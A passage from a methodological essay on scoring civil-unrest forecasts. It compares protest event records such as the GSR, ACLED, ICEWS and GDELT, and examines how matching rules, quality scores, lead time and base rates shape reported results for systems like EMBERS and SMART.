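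The date of an event is comparatively easy for a human reader to identify. The GSR has separate fields for the day of the event and the day a newspaper reported it. When McCarthy and colleagues compared police records with media reports of protests in Washington, DC, they found good agreement on dates and purposes but less on crowd size. A program, however, has to use the article's publication date to work out what "last Tuesday" means. If a web page has no publication date, Saraf and Ramakrishnan's software uses the day it downloaded the page.

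Cities are harder to identify, because most articles name several places. Lee, Liu and Ward (2016), in *Lost in Space*, took 250 articles about protests in China and found 614 place names, of which only 314 were places where a protest happened. ICEWS assigns an event to the place name closest to the verb that describes the action. One article with a Beijing dateline described a strike by more than 7,000 workers near Dongguan, in Guangdong province, and ICEWS placed the strike in Beijing. ICEWS also gave Beijing as the location of a protest by textile workers who blocked a railway in Heilongjiang and delayed the train to Beijing.

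Across the 250 articles, ICEWS placed more than 30 too many protests in Beijing and missed more than 30 in Guangdong. Such errors shift protests towards the capital, so they don't average out. Demarest and Langer cite a similar finding for GDELT. Lee and his co-authors trained a classifier to classify each place name using its neighbouring words, how often it appears and the content of the sentences containing it. It was right about 75 per cent of the time in China, compared with 51 per cent for a method that accepts every place name. These figures are for provinces, which are easier to identify than cities.

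ICEWS also allows only one location per article. In the Syrian articles that Lee and colleagues examined, more than 30 per cent described events in several places. An article about a national strike could therefore produce a row for one city and none for the others.

Finally, someone has to combine articles about the same march into one event. GDELT created two events from two articles about the same three weeks of Turkish protests because the articles appeared on different days.

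Losses along this chain multiply. Suppose that listed newspapers report half of all marches like the teachers', that coders catch 70 per cent of those, and that 90 per cent of the rows have the right date and 90 per cent the right city. Then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 28 per cent of the marches, are recorded as a yes for the right city-day. These rates are invented, but coders in the European projects caught no more than 70 per cent.

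### Five records and their units

| Record | Coding | What a row describes | Sources | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSR | People | A protest, with its date, city, reason and group | Leading newspapers, ten Latin American countries | Closed, still in use as test data |
| ACLED | People | An act of political violence, a protest or a riot | Local to international media, NGOs and local partners | Worldwide, updated weekly |
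| ICEWS | Software | One actor doing something to another | International and regional news | Superseded by POLECAT |
| GDELT | Software | One actor doing something to another | Very large collection of online news | Updated daily |
| SPEED | Software and people | A protest or other political event | News websites and newspaper archives | Research archive |

The GSR began as a monthly list of events "for which a warning would have been expected", which its sponsor, IARPA, promised the teams in its *OSI Overview Briefing*. According to Reed, in *Open Source Indicators Project*, the catalogue entry for the programme's published data, manual coding ended in March 2015. Some must have continued or resumed, because Saraf and Ramakrishnan use MITRE's coding from October to December of that year. Researchers kept using the older data. *Identifying geopolitical event precursors using attention-based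 LSTMs* uses GSR events from July 2012 to December 2014 to test forecasts from news articles, and SMART's tests also fall within those dates.

ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, has become the usual choice for new work. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) calls it the standard ground truth for conflict research. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) describes it as the only global conflict record, to its authors' knowledge, that people code and update every week. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Demarest and Langer found that ACLED had more precise locations and was less prone to reporting bias than the Social Conflict Analysis Database, which also covers protests. But ACLED's coverage of Latin America starts in 2018, so it can't be used to check the GSR for the years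 in which EMBERS and SMART were tested.

ICEWS and GDELT both use CAMEO, a scheme that sorts political actions into 20 main types, one of which is protest. The software looks for a subject, a verb and an object. In a comparison of these records in *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) show how a sentence in which US Secretary of State John Kerry complains about Russia's support for Syria's president becomes "US government, disapprove, Russian government". This format suits diplomacy better than street protest. Wang and colleagues note that ICEWS was meant for strategic interactions, often between states, while the GSR was meant for local events.

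Counting rows also makes GDELT look larger than it is, because one news event can produce several rows, one for each pair of actors and each type of action. *CEHA* (2024), which introduces a dataset on conflict in the Horn of Africa, puts GDELT at 563 million entries. Olsen, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest*, count just under two million events in ACLED. GDELT therefore has nearly 300 times as many rows, but that ratio is a poor guide to how many more events it covers.

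Olsen and colleagues also describe POLECAT, which its developers introduced in 2023 as a replacement for ICEWS. It uses language models and other trained classifiers, whereas the original ICEWS coder relied on lists of word patterns. Better classifiers could avoid errors like the Pope's "demonstration", but the dataset would still miss marches that no newspaper reported.

In SPEED, the Social, Political and Economic Event Database, software selects articles and marks the names of people and places, and human coders assemble these into events. The Cline Center's *The Social, Political and Economic Event Database Project (SPEED)* describes an archive that draws on more than 5,000 news feeds in 120 countries, with the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covering 1946 to 2006. Olsen and colleagues count only about 62,000 events in SPEED, which suggests how much labor human coding takes.

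### How far the records agree

If these records all captured the same protests, their daily counts would rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues tested this for protests in the GSR, SPEED, ICEWS and GDELT. They measured the correlation between records, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. They also checked for matches, which are days when both records have a protest.

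| Records | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.229 |
| ICEWS and GDELT | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | Matches | 17.2% |
| SPEED and ICEWS | Matches | 10.3% |

These figures are low. A correlation of 0.222 means that one series accounts for about 5 per cent of the daily variation in the other (0.222²). Agreement was better for countries that the Western press covers more often, such as Brazil. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the automatic systems' reliance on English-language news. Agreement also improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, and when the researchers compared weeks or months instead of days.

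A small model shows why surges help. Let the true number of protests per day have mean m and variance V, and let two records each pick up any given protest with probability p, independently of each other. Neither record invents or misdates anything. The correlation between their daily counts is then

r = pV / (pV + (1 − p)m)

If p = 0.3, each record captures 30 per cent of events. With an average of three protests a day, occurring at random at a steady rate, the variance equals the mean, so V = 3 and the correlation between the records is r = 0.3. Two records can therefore correlate as weakly as ICEWS and GDELT do simply because each misses 70 per cent of events. If the period includes a large wave of protest that raises V to 30 while the mean stays at three, the correlation rises to 0.81, although each record still misses 70 per cent of events. The correlation is higher because both records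 capture the wave, which dominates the comparison.

Weekly counts agree better than daily counts partly because protests come in waves that last longer than a day, which raises the variance of weekly totals relative to their mean. If each day were independent of the last, the mean and variance would both be seven times as large for weeks as for days, and r would stay the same. Small dating errors also cancel within a week. If one record puts Tuesday's march on Wednesday, the error changes both daily counts but not the weekly total.

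City-day forecasts get little benefit from either effect. Each one is checked against the record for a single city on a single day, so placing an event in the wrong city makes the label wrong, though it wouldn't change a national count. Wang and colleagues' correlations are for whole countries, so agreement on city-days is probably lower.

A correlation can't show which of two records is wrong. But GDELT has included a web link for most events since April 2013, so Wang and colleagues could check its records. They started with 431,549 protest records up to 2 July 2014, of which 344,481 had a working link. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 events that looked likely to be protests. A classifier labelled only 49.5 per cent of these as referring to actual protests, roughly the share the researchers had found when people coded 1,000 records. They conclude that 21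 per cent of the valid links pointed to a true protest event.

The 21 per cent figure doesn't quite match the published numbers. Taking 49.5 per cent of 113,932 gives about 56,400, or 16 per cent of the valid links, so the 21 per cent presumably comes from a slightly different count. By either figure, most of GDELT's protest records did not correspond to a distinct protest. ICEWS did much better. About 80 per cent of its keyword-filtered events were protests, and fewer than 20 per cent of its records were duplicates.

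The 21 per cent excludes repeated reports of real protests as well as errors, so it is not a simple error rate. A repeat with the same city and date does not change a yes-or-no label, but if a later article gives the same march a new date, a quiet day can be wrongly labelled yes. Wang and colleagues note that GDELT and ICEWS were not designed to remove duplicates, and that some researchers have used the number of repeats as a sign of an event's importance.

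GDELT's source list has also changed over time, so a rise in its protest count can mean more protests or more websites on the list. Wang and colleagues criticise the project for not being entirely open about the changes. ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources over nearly 25 years.

### What a zero means

A label of 0 can mean that nobody protested, that people protested but no listed newspaper reported it, or that nobody was compiling the record at the time.

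Missing records are easy to mistake for an absence of unrest. MITRE produced no GSR for Argentina, Brazil or Venezuela in October 2015, so treating the missing rows as zeros would wrongly show no unrest in those countries that month. ACLED's African data nominally begin in 1997 but are sparse before 2002, so *The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of land deals and dissent in Africa, repeats its analysis without the earliest deals. ACLED's data for recent weeks can also be incomplete because some events are added late.

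Unreported protests are harder to deal with because they leave no gap in the data. Let π be the share of days on which a city really has a protest, and r the chance that such a day gets an entry. Assuming that the record contains no false entries, the chance that a protest took place on a day with no entry is

P(protest | no entry) = π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

The table applies this to three invented cities that are equally restless, with a protest on 30 per cent of days.

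| City | Chance of an entry (r) | Days with an entry | Chance of a protest on a day without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 0.9 | 27% | 4% |
| Provincial city | 0.5 | 15% | 18% |
| Remote town | 0.1 | 3% | 28% |

A zero in the event records is good evidence of a quiet day in the capital, but it is almost useless in the remote town, where it lowers the chance of a protest only from 30 to 28 per cent. The town would also look far more peaceful than the capital in these records.

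Real records show signs of this. In the African data that *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) examines, ACLED's event counts rise with a country's population (correlation 0.59). More people may mean more conflict, more reporting of it, or both, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Weidmann could check media coverage more directly in Afghanistan, because leaked US military files provided a second list of armed clashes. According to Demarest and Langer, he found that the media were significantly more likely to report an event in places with mobile phone coverage.

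Places with poor phone coverage also produce few tweets. A model would then predict no unrest, the event record would show none, and the forecast would count as correct even if half the town had protested.

An event record can also show no event after a clear announcement. In *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*, Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) describe a system from HRL, one of EMBERS's two competitors, that searched for posts containing a protest word and a future date. They tested it against a news record they compiled themselves, which had 4,825 events in the ten GSR countries between July and November 2013. Of the system's 2,596 forecasts for that period, 1,192 (46 per cent) matched an event on the exact date and within 100 kilometres.

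The other 1,404 did not match, although the posts were rarely off the subject. Of the 2,859 selected posts that the researchers read, only 108 were about sport, concerts, other public functions or idle chatter. No doubt some organisers cancelled or moved their protests, and the system misread some dates and places. Some protests may have gone ahead without a major newspaper mentioning them. The scoring counts all of these as false alarms.

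### Automating the GSR

MITRE employed 10 to 15 analysts, two quality controllers and a manager to maintain the GSR, which took 258 to 358 working hours a week. Saraf and Ramakrishnan, of the EMBERS team, built AutoGSR to do the same job with less labour. It collects articles that contain a protest keyword and discards sports pages, lists of headlines and phrases such as "poner en marcha". Four classifiers then estimate the probability that an article reports a protest, and other models suggest the date, city, group and reason. At least two analysts accept or correct each suggestion, and a third person settles disagreements. The system then merges duplicates.

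This cut the work to 75 to 100 hours a week, a saving of just over 70 per cent. AutoGSR also processes Spanish and Portuguese articles in the original, so it does not depend on English. The next table compares it with MITRE's record. Precision is the share of AutoGSR's events that are also in the GSR, and recall is the share of GSR events that AutoGSR found, both for December 2015. The correlations compare daily counts with the GSR's in the last months of 2015.

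| Country | AutoGSR precision | AutoGSR recall | AutoGSR correlation | ICEWS correlation | GDELT correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Mexico | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.35 |
| Paraguay | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Venezuela | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

AutoGSR's correlation with the GSR averages 0.57 across the ten countries, compared with 0.17 for GDELT and 0.14 for ICEWS (which has no figure for El Salvador). This gap supports the view that reading local newspapers in their own language matters a great deal.

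Saraf and Ramakrishnan call the precision and recall "near perfect". This is hard to accept for Argentina, where AutoGSR missed half of the events. In Mexico, AutoGSR found 86 per cent of the events and almost everything it found was in the GSR, yet its daily counts followed the GSR less closely than GDELT's did. This may be because AutoGSR and MITRE often recorded the same protests on different days. The matching method gave partial credit for dates less than seven days apart, so such differences would hardly affect precision or recall, but they would greatly weaken a daily correlation. The daily correlation is more relevant to next-day forecasts.

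Precision was low in Brazil because one entry in AutoGSR's source list was wrong. MITRE's analysts read the website of the newspaper *O Globo*, while AutoGSR collected articles from every site of the same media group, including a live news portal. The portal published successive versions of developing stories, and AutoGSR counted them as separate protests. This produced about four extra events for every one that matched.

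Besides AutoGSR, another IARPA project, Solutions for Coding Societal Events, included a prototype for extracting civil unrest events from text (final report, Air Force Research Laboratory 2016). Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EMBERS, would prefer open competitions in which several teams code the same set of articles, some of them already coded by hand. This would show whether two systems disagree because they use different articles or because they code the same articles differently. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine this from their own comparison of finished databases.

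### Is a curated record good enough?

Researchers who score forecasts against the GSR rarely defend the practice at length, but the argument for it seems to run as follows:

1. Nearly every entry describes a protest that took place.
2. Nearly every entry has the right date and city.
3. The missing protests matter less to users, or their absence affects all forecasting systems equally.
4. The people who compile the record have no stake in the forecasts.
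5. Therefore, a system that scores better against the record is better at forecasting unrest.

For a human-coded record, the easiest claim to defend is that the entries are real. European coders agreed on only 60 to 70 per cent of protests, but most of the rest were probably real protests that one coder registered and the other overlooked. The claim clearly does not hold for GDELT.

Dates and cities are less certain. Weidmann found enough disagreement about location in Afghanistan to advise against analysis at distances below 50 kilometres. Marches in a city should be easier to locate than clashes in a rural war zone, and the Washington police records support this, though only for dates. But Washington has more reporters than most places in Paraguay, so the result may not hold there. Comparing the GSR with police or municipal files from a few Latin American cities would give better evidence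 than either the Afghan or the Washington records.

The claim about missing protests is the weakest. Newspapers omit small, peaceful and remote events far more often than others, so the gaps are not random. One defense is that IARPA wanted warnings of significant events, and that coverage in a leading newspaper is a reasonable test of significance. This defense works for the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013, but less well for a forecast about one provincial city, where a newspaper in the capital may not cover a strike that matters a great deal to residents.

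The gaps also affect some systems more than others. A model that uses the same newspapers as the coders, or fills in likely cities from past GSR entries as EMBERS did, can learn which events and places the newspapers tend to cover. A model that uses only tweets may lose points for correctly forecasting a march that never reaches the record, so comparing the two by their GSR scores would be unfair to it. Comparing models that use the same tweets for the same cities and days is much safer because the record has the same gaps for both, though one may still just be better at predicting coverage.

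Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that they took no part in compiling the GSR, and MITRE had no forecasting system in the competition. AutoGSR weakened this separation between forecasting and record-keeping, because the EMBERS team used AutoGSR's output both to retrain its models and to evaluate their forecasts. Analysts check each entry, which provides some protection, but they see only the articles that the team's software selects. This problem does not affect SMART's results, because its labels predate AutoGSR.

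## Matching a forecast to a recorded event

Before anyone can count hits, someone has to decide which forecast goes with which event. Zhao shows this with an example from the Mexican state of Sonora. Suppose a system issues two alerts, one for a strike in Nogales on 4 June and one for a student protest in Hermosillo on 1 June. The event record lists a teachers' protest in Hermosillo on 1 June and a general protest in Navojoa on 4 June.

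Under a strict rule, a forecast is a hit only if the record has an event in the same city on the same date. The Hermosillo forecast is then a hit, the Nogales forecast is a false alarm and the Navojoa event is missed, so precision and recall are both 0.5. Gao and colleagues score SMART this way. Each city-day has one forecast and one label, so nobody has to choose which forecast to match with which event.

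EMBERS alerts could name the wrong city and the wrong date and still count. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set three conditions for pairing an alert with an event:

1. The system issued the alert before a newspaper reported the event.
2. The alert and the event are in the same country.
3. The predicted date and the actual date are no more than seven days apart.

An optional fourth condition requires the two places to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Without it, both Sonora alerts are hits, and precision and recall rise to 1. Applying the limit returns both scores to 0.5, because Nogales is nearly 500 kilometres from Navojoa.

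These tolerances are wide. A margin of seven days either way covers 15 dates, and Mexico had about 3.6 GSR events a day in 2012 and 2013, so without the distance limit a typical Mexican alert could match more than 50 events. In El Salvador the distance limit makes no difference, because the country is less than 300 kilometres long.

Some leniency is reasonable because an embassy that expects a march on Thursday is better prepared for one on Friday than an embassy that expects nothing. A wide window also keeps some correct forecasts from being counted as misses because of errors in the GSR's own dates and places. But a hit under this rule is weak evidence that a system can forecast unrest in a particular city on a particular day.

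### Lead time and the four dates

An alert and its event have four dates between them. Muthiah (2014), in *Forecasting Protests by Detecting Future Time Mentions in News and Social Media*, gives an example from Quito, in Ecuador:

| Date | What happens | Quito example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | The system issues the alert | 27 December 2013 |
| Event date | People protest | 2 January 2014 |
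| Predicted event date | The alert expects the protest | 4 January 2014 |
| Reported date | A newspaper reports the protest | 5 January 2014 |

Lead time runs from the forecast date to the reported date, so here it is nine days. The two-day error in the predicted date does not affect it. The alert gave only six days' notice of the protest itself, and the newspaper's delay supplied the other three:

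lead time = (event date − forecast date) + (reported date − event date)

The first bracket can be negative, because an alert sent after a protest still qualifies if no newspaper has reported the protest yet. If the same alert had been sent on 3 January, a day after the protest, its lead time would still have been two days. An average lead time of several days can include such alerts, because alerts sent weeks ahead raise the average.

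The cut-off also varied a little. *Bayesian Model Fusion for Forecasting Civil Unrest* (Hoegh, Leman and colleagues, 2015), a paper on combining the alerts from EMBERS's models, excludes a pair only when the lead time is below zero, which would allow an alert sent on the day the newspaper reported the event.

A long lead time is not always hard to achieve. The EMBERS baseline model used only past GSR entries. If a kind of event had appeared at least twice in the past three months, the model forecast it again two weeks ahead. Any of its alerts that matched a recorded event therefore added a long lead time to the average.

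Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alert quality fell as lead time increased, but rose again at long lead times. They attribute the recovery to Facebook event pages and similar sources, which can give the details of a planned protest well in advance.

### The quality score

The quality score gives up to one point for each of four parts of an alert, for a maximum of 4:

quality = date + location + type + population

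The date score is 1 − min(d, 7)/7, where d is the number of days between the predicted and actual dates, so it falls by one seventh for each day of error and reaches zero at a week. The population score is 1 if the alert names the right group, such as teachers or farmers, and 0 otherwise. The type score gives a third of a point for forecasting civil unrest, a third for the right reason and a third for correctly predicting whether the protest would be violent.

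The EMBERS papers score location in three ways. The tiered version gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The other two use the distance k in kilometres between the predicted and recorded cities:

2014 distance score = 0.33 + 0.66 × (1 − min(k, 300)/300)

2016 distance score = 1 − min(k, 300)/300

Muthiah and colleagues work through a real case. On 3 March 2013, EMBERS forecast that people in education would hold a non-violent protest over employment and wages on 10 March in Curitiba, the capital of the Brazilian state of Paraná. The GSR records a non-violent protest by the same group on 8 March, but it was over housing and took place in Matinhos, a seaside town 84.5 kilometres away. A newspaper reported the protest on 9 March, so the lead time was six days.

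The dates are two days apart, so the date score is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. The population score is 1. The alert had the wrong reason, so the type score is 0.66 (the paper rounds each third down to 0.33). The total depends on the location formula, and the table includes two variants that other EMBERS work used. The totals are calculated before rounding the date and distance scores.

| Version | Date | Location | Type | Population | Total |
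|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered location | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 3.03 |
| 2016 distance score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1 | 3.09 |
| 2014 distance score | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1 | 3.18 |
| Hoegh and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.71 |
| Muthiah's thesis | 1.43 | 1.44 | not scored | not scored | 2.87 |

Hoegh and colleagues give no credit for just forecasting that unrest will occur. They give two thirds of a point for forecasting the reason correctly, which this alert did not do. Muthiah leaves out the type and population scores and doubles the date and location scores to keep the maximum at 4. Quality scores from different EMBERS papers are therefore not directly comparable. IARPA's first-year target was an average score of 3.0, and this pair of alert and event can score above or below that depending on the formula.

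A score above 3 out of 4 also makes this forecast look better than it was, because the alert had the wrong city, date and reason. Under the strict rule, it would produce two errors, a false alarm for Curitiba on 10 March and a missed event in Matinhos on 8 March, unless the GSR contained other events that fitted.

An earlier version of the same paper by Muthiah and colleagues scores this alert at 3.03 but gives the recorded city as Ângulo. Ângulo is also in Paraná, so the tiered score stays the same, but the town is more than 300 kilometres from Curitiba. At that distance, the 2016 distance formula would give a total of only 2.37, and the optional distance limit would rule out the match.

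### Pairing many alerts with many events

A scorer has a month's alerts and a month's events, and many alerts could match several events. EMBERS used maximum-weight bipartite matching to pair them. "Bipartite" means that every link joins members of two separate groups, here an alert and an event. The scorer links each pair that meets the conditions and sets the link's weight to its quality score. The method then selects the set of links with the highest total weight, using each alert and each event at most once. Any event left over is a miss, and any alert left over is a false alarm, though an alert unmatched in one month could still match an event in the next.

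Take two invented alerts and two invented events in Mexico, all non-violent:

| | Event 1: farmers, Monterrey, 5 May | Event 2: teachers, Guadalajara, 7 May |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert A: teachers, Guadalajara, 5 May** | 2.00 | 3.71 |
| **Alert B: farmers, Monterrey, 7 May** | 3.71 | 2.00 |

The scores are based on tiered location and the assumption that each alert has the right reason for the group it names. Pairing A with event 2 and B with event 1 gives a total of 7.43, while the other pairing gives 4.00. The method therefore matches the alerts about teachers and farmers to the events involving the same groups, with an average quality of 3.71.

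These links cross in time, because alert A has the earlier predicted date but is matched to the later event. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention the criticism that such a match ignores the order of events, and they also test non-crossing matching, which forbids it. Under that rule, both alerts can match only if A goes with event 1 and B with event 2. Precision and recall are still 1, but average quality falls to 2.00. If the 300-kilometre limit also applies, neither pair qualifies, because Monterrey and Guadalajara are too far apart. Non-crossing matching can then keep only one of the good pairs from the crossing match, and precision and recall fall to 0.5.

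In this example the crossing match is clearly the sensible one, because both alerts identified a real protest and were off by two days. The non-crossing rule is more useful when several similar protests occur in succession in the same city, because it prevents an alert for the first from being matched to the last. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied the rule to EMBERS, the number of matches and the overall quality fell, but EMBERS still did better than forecasts from base rates.

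Muthiah pairs alerts with events using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that finds the set of pairs with the best total without checking every possible set. Checking them all would take too long, because ten alerts and ten events already allow 3.6 million complete one-to-one pairings. Zhao also describes a many-to-many rule, under which one forecast can match several events. This rule would suit an alert for a nationwide strike, but it could also let one vague alert match dozens of unrelated marches.

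### Extra alerts and lucky matches

Choosing matches to maximize the total score can turn a poor alert into a hit. Suppose alert A scores 3.5 with event 1 and 3.4 with event 2, while alert B scores 1.5 with event 1 and does not qualify for event 2. Matching A with event 1 would make B a false alarm and leave event 2 unmatched. Matching A with event 2 and B with event 1 gives a higher total, 4.9, so the method uses those matches and B becomes a hit. Precision and recall both rise from 0.5 to 1.

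Hoegh and colleagues call the matching algorithm a "necessary evil" for this reason. They say surplus alerts can match "fortuitously" with events they were not about, and one of their published pairs has a quality score of only 1.52. They stress that surplus alerts lower precision when they match no event and lower average quality when they match one by luck. Both effects are real, but lucky matches also raise recall and can keep precision up.

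Suppose a system uses only the fact that Mexico has three or four protests a day. It issues that many alerts for each day, all for Monterrey, and varies the group and reason so that the alerts don't count as duplicates. Without the distance limit, almost all the alerts and events would be matched, so precision and recall would both be close to 1. Each match with an event on the predicted day would score 1 for the date and at least a third each for location and type, so the average quality would be at least about 1.67. This modest score would be the only sign that the system had no information about where the protests would be.

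EMBERS reduced surplus alerts by discarding exact duplicates and treating two alerts as one if they differed only in date, by up to two days. Hoegh and colleagues also grouped similar alerts from five models and used the previous month's matches to estimate how likely each kind of group was to match an event. The probability was 0.21 for a group with an alert from the planned-protest model alone, and 0.51 if the group also included an alert from a second model, which looked for growing clusters of protest tweets. The system issued an alert only if the probability exceeded a threshold that the user could set.

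They trained this method on data from May 2013 and tested it on data from June 2013 in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Higher thresholds lowered recall, but they raised precision and lifted average quality well above 3.0 in all three countries, largely by removing matches that scored below 2.

Their work also shows that an alert's success depends partly on the other alerts. If the system withholds one alert, the event it would have matched can match another alert, which may turn from a false alarm into a hit. With 31 possible combinations of models, finding the best policy would mean repeating the matching for each of the roughly two billion (2³¹) choices. Hoegh and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities as if the system issued every alert.

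Narrowing the window and scoring the same alerts again directly tests how lenient the matching is. Muthiah narrowed the window from seven days to one for the planned-protest model and reports that performance "degrades quite gracefully". However, that test used the quality score, which covers only matched pairs. If a narrower window breaks a match, the pair drops out of the average instead of lowering it. Precision and recall at each width would have shown how many hits depended on the wide window.

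A forecast of counts can be scored without pairing each predicted protest with a recorded one. For example, a scorer can simply compare a forecast of 12 protests with a record of 15. Part of the Mercury Challenge, a later IARPA competition, was to forecast daily, weekly or monthly counts of non-violent unrest in Jordan and Egypt, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Mercury Challenge to develop innovative forecasts*. But a count for a whole country doesn't show which cities will have unrest.

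### The IARPA targets and the EMBERS results

Muthiah and colleagues report the results alongside the targets IARPA set for the end of each year of the programme. The probability score is the reversed Brier score, on which 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Month 12: target | Month 12: result | Month 24: target | Month 24: result | Month 36: target | Month 36: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time in days | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
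| Average probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Average quality score | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

EMBERS met 11 of the 15 targets. It missed the quality target every year, by a smaller margin each time, and missed the final recall target by 0.01. Jason Matheny, the programme manager, told AFCEA that the programme had met its early targets for accuracy, lead time, precision and recall. The EMBERS figures for lead time, precision and recall are consistent with this, but its quality score, the measure closest to accuracy in the everyday sense, was well below target at month 12.

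Lead time was the easiest target to meet, which surprised the team. Muthiah and colleagues explain that organisers sometimes announce protests several weeks ahead. The baseline model's fixed two-week horizon probably helped too.

The month-12 results are the most likely to include many lucky matches, because recall was high and quality was low. By month 36, average quality had risen by 0.83 points and precision by 0.28, with almost no loss of recall. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for these later results, unless the scoring rules also became more generous.

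Even so, an average quality of 3.4 does not establish that EMBERS usually named the right city. Under tiered location scoring, an alert scores 3.33 if only the state and city are wrong, and 3.67 if only the city is wrong. EMBERS could therefore average 3.4 without naming a single correct city. That is unlikely, but the separate scores are needed to check how often the city was right.

Muthiah gives separate location scores for the planned-protest model in March 2014. For alerts from news and blogs, these scores imply an average error of about 15 kilometres in Venezuela, which might still be within the right metropolitan area, and about 100 kilometres in Mexico, which generally means another city. These averages include only alerts that matched an event within 300 kilometres.

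### What live scoring adds

The main strength of the EMBERS results is that MITRE scored live forecasts, which the team could not revise after seeing the news. IARPA also set the scoring criteria, so the team could not wait until it knew the results and then choose the formula that gave the highest official score.

Live scoring also captures failures that a retrospective study can easily leave out. For example, EMBERS missed protests in Brazil after the faulty change to its date software in 2015, and those misses still counted in its score. Researchers who found the same fault while testing on old data would fix it and rerun the test, and readers would see only the corrected result.

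Even with independent evaluation, the team still had an advantage. It could see how earlier alerts had matched the GSR, and it trained a model on those matches to predict the quality score of each new alert. EMBERS could then withhold alerts with low predicted scores. This is legitimate and probably useful to analysts, but some of the improvement over three years may come from learning which kinds of alerts scored well.

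MITRE scored EMBERS on real forecasts of the future, but the scoring rules accepted alerts for the wrong city or the wrong day. Gao and colleagues required SMART's forecasts to match both the city and the day, but they tested them retrospectively. Neither result therefore shows how well SMART would perform in a live test, or how often EMBERS alerts were right about both the city and the day.

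## Base rates and what a score is worth

How much a forecasting score is worth depends on what a forecaster without tweets would have scored on the same days. That baseline score depends mostly on the base rate, the share of days on which a city has a recorded event.

The table shows how a model would do over 1,000 days in four invented cities if it were right on 80 per cent of event days and 80 per cent of quiet days.

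| Base rate | Events caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 of 30 | 194 | 11% | 80% | Always no: 97% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 | 31% | 80% | Always no: 90% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 | 80% | 80% | Either: 50% |
| 81% | 648 of 810 | 38 | 94% | 80% | Always yes: 81% |

The model's accuracy is the same everywhere, but its precision ranges from 11 to 94 per cent. Where events are rare, a fifth of the quiet days is a large number, and the false alarms swamp the correct ones. If s is the recall, c the share of quiet days the model gets right and π the base rate, then

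precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

In three of the four cities, always giving the same answer is more accurate than using the model, because accuracy counts a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad. The model can still give useful warnings, which someone who always answers no never does. In the first city, the chance of an event is 3 per cent overall, 11 per cent when the model issues an alert, and under 1 per cent when it doesn't.

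### When almost every day has a protest

Buenos Aires resembles the last city in the table. *Identifying geopolitical event precursors using attention-based LSTMs* reports tests of six news-based models against the GSR there. One had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.81. With full recall, precision and accuracy can match only if the model gets almost no quiet days right, so it must have predicted unrest almost every day. The best of the six models had an accuracy of 0.82.

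In Brasília, the published scores imply events on about 56 per cent of days, and the best accuracy was 0.83. The best models beat always giving the same answer by about 27 percentage points in Brasília and by one in Buenos Aires, although accuracy was nearly identical in the two cities. Some of the gain in Brasília may be because the researchers shuffled the days before dividing them into training and test sets. They also excluded cities such as Aleppo and Mosul as too imbalanced, because conflict events happened there almost daily.

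The paper's baseline guessed at random, in proportion to the labels in the training data. Such guesses are right on π² + (1 − π)² of days, where π is the share of days labelled yes. When π is 0.81, that is 69 per cent, 12 points worse than always answering yes, so beating this baseline proves little.

A common alternative to accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event day than to a randomly chosen quiet day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model that nearly always answered yes in Buenos Aires had an AUC of 0.76, so its probabilities contained some information that its yes-or-no answers did not.

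The AUC doesn't change with the base rate, but it is reliable only with a reasonable number of both event days and quiet days. Cadena and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for their cascade model in Brazil in June 2013, a month with only one quiet day. The AUC is then the share of event days that the model ranked above that day, here 25 of 29. A different probability for the quiet day could have moved the score anywhere from 0 to 1.

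Their result for Mexico, correct forecasts on 20 of 21 days, has a similar weakness. If Mexico's protests continued at the earlier rate of about 3.6 a day and occurred at random, only 3 per cent of days would have no protest. Always predicting a protest would therefore also be right on about 20 days in 21.

### Resampling to equal classes

Researchers often deal with rare events by resampling, which means changing the mix of days until event days and quiet days are equally common. They can discard quiet days (undersampling), copy event days (oversampling) or invent new event days that resemble the real ones. Gao and colleagues resampled the data in their five-country test of SMART. The effect on a score depends on whether researchers resample the training days, the test days or both.

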